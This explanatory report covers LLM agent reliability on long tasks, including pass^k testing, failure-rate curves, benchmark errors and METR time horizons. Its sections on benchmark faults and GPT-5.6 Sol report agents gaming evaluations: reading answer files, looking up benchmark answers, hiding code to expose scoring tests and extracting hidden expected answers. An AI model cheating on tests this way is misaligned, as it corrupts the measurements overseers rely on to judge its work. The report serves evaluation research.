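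Errors are harder to repair when the agent gets no sign of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 programming trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In the invoice job, the agent might leave out one spelling of Lyon in its first query and then correctly process every invoice it found. Nothing would look wrong until someone compared the results with the full ledger, so checking the list of invoices at the start would save more work than checking each draft.

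Self-conditioning is a reason for a harness to delete errors from the context or replace them with correct steps. This is safe when the error exists only in the text, as with a running total. But if an agent has entered a wrong value in a database, editing the context won't correct the database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value, edited the record and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of the next few entries that were right at the end:

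- A truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length that contained no useful information.
- Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the score to 44%, compared with 50% for the original record.

The two edits differed in several ways, including where the correct value appeared and who seemed to have written it, so the experiment doesn't show why one helped and the other hurt. In another test, with simulated everyday apps, the researchers controlled both whether a database change had happened and the message in the record about it. When the change had not happened, agents completed 28% of tasks if the message reported success, compared with 45% if it reported failure.

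A harness that summarises or repairs an agent's history should therefore keep a plain statement of any error that still has effects, such as "The draft for invoice 1042 is addressed to the wrong customer and needs correcting."

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Some researchers have looked for the same pattern of decay in METR's data, which relate an agent's success to the time a task takes a person. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance. If $T$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length $t$ is

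$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR had measured. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

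The data didn't fit a constant failure rate perfectly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that Ord drew on, reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a factor of about three. People's results fit even less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate predicts that they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

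*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes instead that a longer task is harder mainly because it is more likely to contain one very difficult part. In this model, the chance of success is $T/(T+t)$, which falls much more slowly on long tasks than it would with a constant failure rate. The essay acknowledges that an agent can also fail on an easier part, and suggests that an ideal model would combine both explanations. In a reply, Ord called the constant rate a first approximation that a better model would probably replace.

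In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with task length:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ to be between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The following month, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the claim of a constant rate.

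The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. The table compares the three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, using $\kappa = 0.6$ for the Weibull curve.

| Task length in human time | Constant rate | Hardest part | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |
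| Length at which success is 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has nearly the same shape as the hardest-part model. Ord concluded that estimates of the task length at which agents reach 99% reliability are very uncertain. Someone who needs that reliability for invoices can't estimate this length by extrapolating from the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time.

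Even a good fit wouldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average success rate is 63% for tasks of 10 steps and 31% for tasks of 50. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 63% at 10 steps would mean only 10% at 50. The average falls more slowly because agents have failed almost all the harder tasks by step 50, although the risk within each task never changed. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

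Zhao proved that, in general, a curve that appears to show a falling failure rate can also come from a mixture of tasks in which the rate is constant or even rises. Running the same tasks several times can provide more information. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate, and for some leading models the results pointed to a rising one. But this analysis assumes that the early steps of long tasks are as easy as the same steps in short tasks, which was not true in Zhao's own arithmetic experiments. Checking at fixed points within a task whether the agent is still on course would help settle the question.

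### A million steps without an error

A harness can also use repetition to correct errors before they enter the run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made every move correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

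MAKER treats each move as a separate task:

1. The harness gives the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that will result.
3. The harness discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format, since such replies are more likely to contain errors.
4. The harness collects more replies to the same prompt until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
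5. It passes the winning position to the next call.

If each reply is right with probability $p$ and all wrong replies give the same answer, the chance that the right answer gains a lead of $k$ votes first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

An agent that makes an error on one step in 1,000 has practically no chance of completing a million steps without voting. If it instead samples several answers at each step and accepts the first to lead by two votes, it has a 35% chance, and a lead of three votes raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises slightly faster than the length of the task.

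The calculation depends on errors being independent, but these weren't entirely independent. Some moves were much more error-prone than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In Sinha's running-total task, voting at each turn helped only slightly, perhaps because every vote depended on the same history of earlier errors.

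The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the current position contains almost everything the model needs for the next move. Each move has one right answer, so the harness can count matching replies. It can also finish the vote before making the move, whereas an agent that must send an email to see the response can't vote on that response beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They chose it to test execution and leave open how many important problems can be divided into such small steps.

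In the invoice job, the harness could ask the model several times whether a customer's email disputes an invoice and accept an answer only when it has a clear lead among the votes. This would catch an occasional misreading. But if the accounts department records payments a week late, every vote will rely on the same outdated ledger, and the agent will draft a reminder to a customer who has already paid.

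## Testing whether an agent succeeds every time

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent completes when it attempts each task once. An accounts department that gives an agent similar invoices every week also needs to know whether the agent would get the same invoice right again. It needs to know, too, whether failures are limited to a few kinds of invoice, which a person could handle instead, or could occur on any kind.

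### Three ways to count successes

Testers use three related measures:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed.

Each is an average over tasks. If the agent's chance of success on task $t$ is $p_t$, there are $T$ tasks and the attempts are independent, then

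$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^k.$$

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistent it is. For example, agent A, with a 60% chance of success on every task, would have about the same average as agent B, which always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
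| Agent A | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A developer can find out which tasks Agent B solves and give it only those. Agent A is more useful when a reliable check can identify a good result and failed attempts do no harm, such as when writing a small program that has thorough tests. Agent A would be a bad choice for sending letters to customers.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was near its limit. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks in every run, another third in none, and the rest in some runs but not others. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task in the last group, its pass@1 was 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same pass@1 but a pass^8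 of only 0.4%. However, METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would succeed in all six runs more than half the time. GPT-5 may therefore occasionally fail some of the tasks it solved in every run.

Raising an observed success rate to the power $k$ tends to overstate pass^k when there are few runs. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, a better estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With four successes in five runs, this estimate of pass^3 is 40%, while $0.8^3$ is 51%.

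### From τ-bench to current agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark from the software company Sierra, introduced the measure pass^k. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following written company rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

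Leading models now routinely exceed 80% pass@1 on the older τ-bench tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Sierra has since added a harder set of banking tasks, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe in *τ-Knowledge*. The set has 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents, and some of the tools appear only in those documents. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

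*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a similar test from Microsoft. It has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotels and car insurance, and a run fails if it makes an extra change to the database or leaves out a required one. The last column of the table shows what the result for repeated attempts would be if every task were equally hard.

| Model and test | pass@1 | All attempts succeed | If tasks were equally hard |
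|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) | 2.0% |
| Kimi-K3, Thinkingbox | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | below 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | below 0.1% |

All four models complete some tasks dependably. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that an agent will succeed in all the remaining attempts after succeeding in one. On the banking tasks, this chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5, although Sierra also changed the search tools and reasoning settings between the two tests.

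Repeated attempts can also widen the gap between agents or change which one looks best. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on one attempt and by 30 points on twenty. In the first banking tests, GPT-5.2 had the highest pass@1, but another combination of model and search method had the highest pass^4, which Shi and colleagues report as 13.4%.

Scores on the banking tasks have continued to rise, and the testing company Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Everyday office work is also still difficult for agents. ShellBench, released in November 2026, gives them short requests and untidy collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that agents with leading models failed to complete about four in ten of the 100 tasks.

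### How the kind of work changes the decline

How far success falls on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from under 5 minutes of human work to over 2 hours. The researchers planned three runs of each task with each of two harnesses, and completed 23,392 runs in all. They proposed four measures:

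- The reliability decay curve shows how pass^k changes with task length.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for the parts of a task that the agent completed.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly.

Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The partial-credit scores show a large difference between fields:

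| Field | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents probably stayed reliable at document processing partly because it can take few steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. Short tests can hide differences between models. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored about 75% on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Qwen3 scored 34% and Llama scored 55%.

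Two of the four measures are less informative than they seem. The variance factor follows almost entirely from the pass rates, though Khanal and colleagues interpret a high factor as a sign of a capable model. A pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is small near 0% and 100%. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 72.7% to 48.8%, so its variance should rise from 0.198 to 0.250. That is a factor of 1.26, the same as the study reports.

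The meltdown measure is based on the variety of tools in an agent's last five calls. At the threshold the researchers chose, an agent counts as melting down only if it used at least four different tools in those calls. The measure would therefore never flag an agent stuck repeating one call, but might flag one that is properly doing a task that requires varied tools. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the most meltdowns by this measure on the longest tasks, and they were also among the most successful models.

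### The same tools with different arguments

Two successful runs of the same task may use different steps, which makes an agent harder to test and audit. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 short tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models.

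Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. For example, "search, read, draft" and "search, draft" differ by one deletion and score 0.67. The score for arguments is the share of argument values in either call that appear in both. The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. When a request was vague, the argument score fell to 0.52.

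Models with less consistent tool sequences on a task failed more often. Combinations of model and task with a sequence score of at least 0.90 were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Part of this link comes from the marking, because a run counted as correct only if it used every required tool. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, perhaps because many were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Such differences may matter with other tools, as capitals did in the earlier search for customers in Lyon.

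The final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did. A test should therefore compare tool calls and their effects, not the agent's wording.

### What improves with accuracy and what doesn't

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models for several kinds of reliability. The benchmarks were the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files. The researchers ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings of the request, changes to data formats, and tool errors with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

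Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores. The table compares averages for the four most accurate and the four least accurate agents. The best possible score is 1 on every measure except accuracy.

| Measure | Most accurate four | Least accurate four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 29% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 0.86 |
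| Accuracy kept despite tool errors | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Higher confidence in successes than failures | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 0.97 | 0.82 |

More accurate agents broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success much more realistically. But they were no better at coping with reworded requests, relative to their own starting accuracy. They were also poor at telling which of their results were wrong, and no agent scored above 0.75 on that measure, where 0.5 is chance. An accounts department therefore can't safely check only the drafts that the agent marks as low confidence.

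The score for consistency across repeated runs is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, higher than ten others, because it failed consistently. The score should therefore always be read alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Almost every agent already handled tool errors well, so that part of the score had little room to rise. The four most accurate agents also had the four highest overall reliability scores, so accuracy and reliability are related.

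The researchers kept safety out of the average because the average could hide a rare but serious error. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would also be among the costliest mistakes for an accounts department.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Errors in a test can cause it to fail a good agent or pass a bad one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made their confidence look more realistic, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong. Sierra has since added users' corrections to the older τ-bench tasks.

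Scoring errors matter more when an agent has to pass every attempt. If a scoring program randomly rejects 2% of correct results, a perfect agent has a pass@1 of 98% but a pass^20 of only 67%. The successful runs that Qian found marked as failures on computer-use benchmarks are therefore a particular concern for tests of repeated success.

Other benchmark faults raise agents' scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail and how researchers test them. It cites a reanalysis of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, in which one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after researchers removed tasks with leaked solutions or weak tests. In another study, stronger tests changed about 25% to 41% of leaderboard rankings. The review doesn't follow a formal search procedure, so it shows that these faults occur in widely used benchmarks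 but not how common they are.

The harness can also leak answers. Princeton's researchers found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some had looked up the answers on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. Every task with an Excel file failed in the same harness because a software component was missing. In December 2025, the group removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

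Even a harness without faults affects the score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's developers, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Fable scored 80.4%. The gaps between the models are within the margins of error, but the same model's score differed by up to 5.2 points between harnesses, which readers would miss if a report named only the models.

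Consistency results also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, Khanal and colleagues used 0.7, and Yagubyan used 1.0, so their results are not directly comparable.

Careful checking can catch many of these faults. Two reviewers who hadn't written the banking tasks checked every expected result and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. After the experiments, the researchers checked the trajectories again for unintended shortcuts.

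### A test before use

A company can apply the same methods to its own work. For the invoice agent, a test could go as follows:

1. **Collect cases.** Draw at least 60 past invoices at random, then add a separate group of difficult ones, such as disputes, part payments and odd spellings of a city. Have two people agree on the correct result for each.
2. **Fix the setup.** Record the versions of the model and harness, the instructions, the tools, the temperature and the limits on time and cost.
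3. **Repeat each case.** Run it five times, each time with a fresh copy of the ledger and emails and no ability to contact real customers. Calculate both pass@1 and pass^5.
4. **Vary one thing at a time.** Reword the request, change date formats or the order of fields, make some tool calls fail, and leave out a detail that the agent should ask about.
5. **Check the effects.** Look for missing, wrong and extra changes in the final records. Many failed runs in Thinkingbox ended normally after valid changes, so a tidy final message proves little.
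6. **Keep the evidence.** Save each trajectory with its cost, duration, tool sequence and any rule violations, graded by severity. Read all the failures and a sample of the successes, in case the agent or the scoring program took a shortcut.
7. **Use new cases after a repair.** If the developer changes the agent to fix a failure, the old cases can show that the repair worked but no longer give a fair estimate of reliability.

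A test without failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If an agent handles a randomly chosen case correctly with probability $p$, its chance of handling $n$ cases without a failure is $p^n$. The lowest value of $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% is $0.05^{1/n}$. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Cases without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
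|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an agent passes every case in a large test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. At that confidence level, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 cases if none fail and 473 if one does.

The 299 runs have to use different invoices, because running one invoice 299 times would show that the agent handles that invoice dependably but almost nothing about the others. If all 60 random invoices pass all five runs, the company can be 95% confident that the agent would fail at least once in five runs on fewer than 5% of similar invoices. Those 300 runs don't support a 1% limit, because runs of the same invoice are not independent evidence about other invoices. Such limits hold only while new invoices resemble the tested ones and the model and harness stay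 the same.

The number of test cases needed depends on what happens to a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, but it can't work unsupervised. If someone in accounts reads every draft, 60 cases may be enough to start. If the agent sends the reminders itself, then even after 299 cases without a failure, it could still send about three wrong letters in a night of 300 invoices.

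## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

A test on 60 invoices can show whether an agent is ready to handle invoices, but not whether it could take on a bigger job, such as rewriting the billing software, or how it compares with last year's agents. For such comparisons, METR uses time horizons, which put very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person.

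### Timing people, then running agents

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 but kept the method, which METR describes on its page of results:

1. **Collect tasks.** The January set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours, and none exceeds 30 hours. A program can check whether each one succeeded.
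2. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.
3. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task six or eight times, and each run either passes or fails. Reviewers look for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.
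4. **Fit a curve.** The curve relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that 20 versions of one problem don't dominate the result.
5. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

METR times people who are new to each task. Someone who already knew the software might finish a two-hour task much faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

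METR also doesn't count a batch of short tasks as one long task. If each of 300 invoices takes a person five minutes, the batch takes 25 hours, but METR would treat it as a five-minute task done 300 times. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore manage the whole batch, even though another with a 12-hour horizon may not be able to do half of it. METR's typical long task is more like finding the faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

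### From the curve to a time horizon

In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the curve. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the agent's predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The fit chooses two numbers for each agent. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, because the chance is exactly one half when $t = h$. The second, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

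$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99.

METR's figures for GPT-5 from August 2025 can serve as an example. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes METR's report. The two figures determine the slope:

$$25 = 137 \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} \approx 0.81.$$

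With this slope, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

### Why METR gives no 99% figure

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates the data can't support. The table applies it to GPT-5 and to Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
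|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 18 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 5 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

Opus 4.6 was much stronger than GPT-5, yet the formula gives it a shorter horizon at 99%. This is partly because the GPT-5 figures come from an earlier set of tasks and an earlier version of the fit. The 99% figure is also very sensitive to small changes. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 14 seconds if its 80% horizon had been 20 minutes, and 54 seconds if it had been 30 minutes.

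The shape of METR's curve adds to the problem. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

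METR doesn't give a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR would need about 300 different tasks at each length, similar to the 299 invoices in the earlier example.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as those at 50% and 80%.

### From 50 minutes to the end of the scale

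METR's estimates grew quickly during 2025 and early 2026:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the abstract of the original paper. Ord's half-life calculation used a slightly higher one, 59 minutes.

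The original paper found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger set of tasks, their doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, or about six and a half months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the leading model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

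The estimates also became less certain as they grew. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and METR had to estimate the lengths of many of those because it had no successful human attempt to time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

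### How far an estimate can move

METR's March note shows how much Opus 4.6's 50% horizon depends on reasonable choices about the data:

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Do both | 5 h 20 min |

Published tasks are a concern because a model may have seen their solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the most important ones. The drop came mainly from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. A few tasks can therefore change the measured horizon by hours even if nothing is wrong with them.

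The correction for errors in human times is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of several of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR simulated extra errors and extrapolated backwards to estimate the result with no errors, a method it describes as very uncertain.

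Other corrections raise the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out. If some people give up on a task, the average time of those who finish makes it look easier than it is. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. If human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

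The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also double, but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that affects only the hard tasks could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

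Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were little harder for the models than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

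### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

In June 2026, the treatment of cheating made a bigger difference than any of these statistical choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

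METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the standard method | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 270 hours are nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the interval in the second row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR extrapolated both numbers, because no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends on its exact slope. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the results for several long tasks that would have helped determine that slope.

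The three figures also suit different purposes. A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. But someone who hands over a job needs a usable result, and a program that passes its tests by reading the answers isn't one. For that person, 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure.

METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

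### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR had reached the limit of what its old tasks could measure, and on 20 November 2026 it reported results from a harder set in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by about ten in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the seven-month rate in the original paper.

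The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

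Models are improving on such tasks too. METR now rates the test designs of Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can apparently pass that bar even if METR's staff wouldn't use it.

The gap between these tasks and programming may come from training. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, and people may still disagree. This makes such tasks hard to use in both training and benchmarks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

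METR had seen signs of this earlier. Its original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. In later research, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

### What happens to tasks people actually delegate

Companies that use agents can measure how often the agents finish work that staff delegate to them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work, so the average doesn't reliably predict success on any one job.

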